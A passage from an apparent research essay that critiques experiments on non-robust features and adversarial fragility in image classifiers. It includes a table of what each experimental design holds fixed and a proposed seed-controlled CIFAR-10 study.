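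The selection of images also weakens the blurring test. The standard network is wrong on every jammed image by definition, so any change to its predictions can only raise its accuracy on those images, just as it can only lower accuracy on images the network had classified correctly. A fairer comparison would train two standard networks with different random seeds and apply the same blur to images that one classifies correctly and the other doesn't. If accuracy recovered just as much, the effect would come from uncertain predictions in general, not from non-robust features.

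The transplant is a weak test for a similar reason. The new images kept the broad structure of photographs that the network classified easily, and it still recognised 85.1% of such photographs after they were blurred, so the added detail would have had to outweigh strong evidence for another class.

The jammed sets of different architectures had little in common, with an intersection over union usually below 0.15 for any two sets. So the images alone don't determine where non-robust features mislead a network. The architecture and the training run matter too, but without a comparison between seeds, we can't tell how much depends on the random initialisation.

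### What each design holds fixed

| Design | Held fixed | Varied | Causes it can't tell apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer between seeds | Images, architecture, training method | Starting weights, usually batch order | For shared weaknesses, the data and gradient descent |
| Transfer between architectures | Images, gradient descent | Architecture, starting weights | Patterns in the data and a common tendency to rely on them |
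| Nakkiran's corrected attack | Images, architecture, training method | Starting weights, direction of the attack | Leftover starting weights and private effects of the updates |
| Black and white squares | Architecture, initialisation method | Length of training, noise | Faulty labels and the updates that fit them |
| SAM and standard training | Images, architecture | Training objective | Removal of leftover weights and prevention of new bugs |
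| Transfer from slightly robust networks | Images, source architecture | Strength of adversarial training | More universal features and less private sensitivity |
| Jammed images | Images, architecture within each pair | Standard or adversarial training | Misleading features and ordinary differences between runs |

All of these experiments use gradient descent, so they can't measure how much of the shared fragility gradient descent causes. Training networks from identical starting weights on separate halves of CIFAR-10 would at least help separate the effects of the data from those of random initialisation. Weaknesses that persist when the images change but disappear when the starting weights change would have to come from the initialisation.
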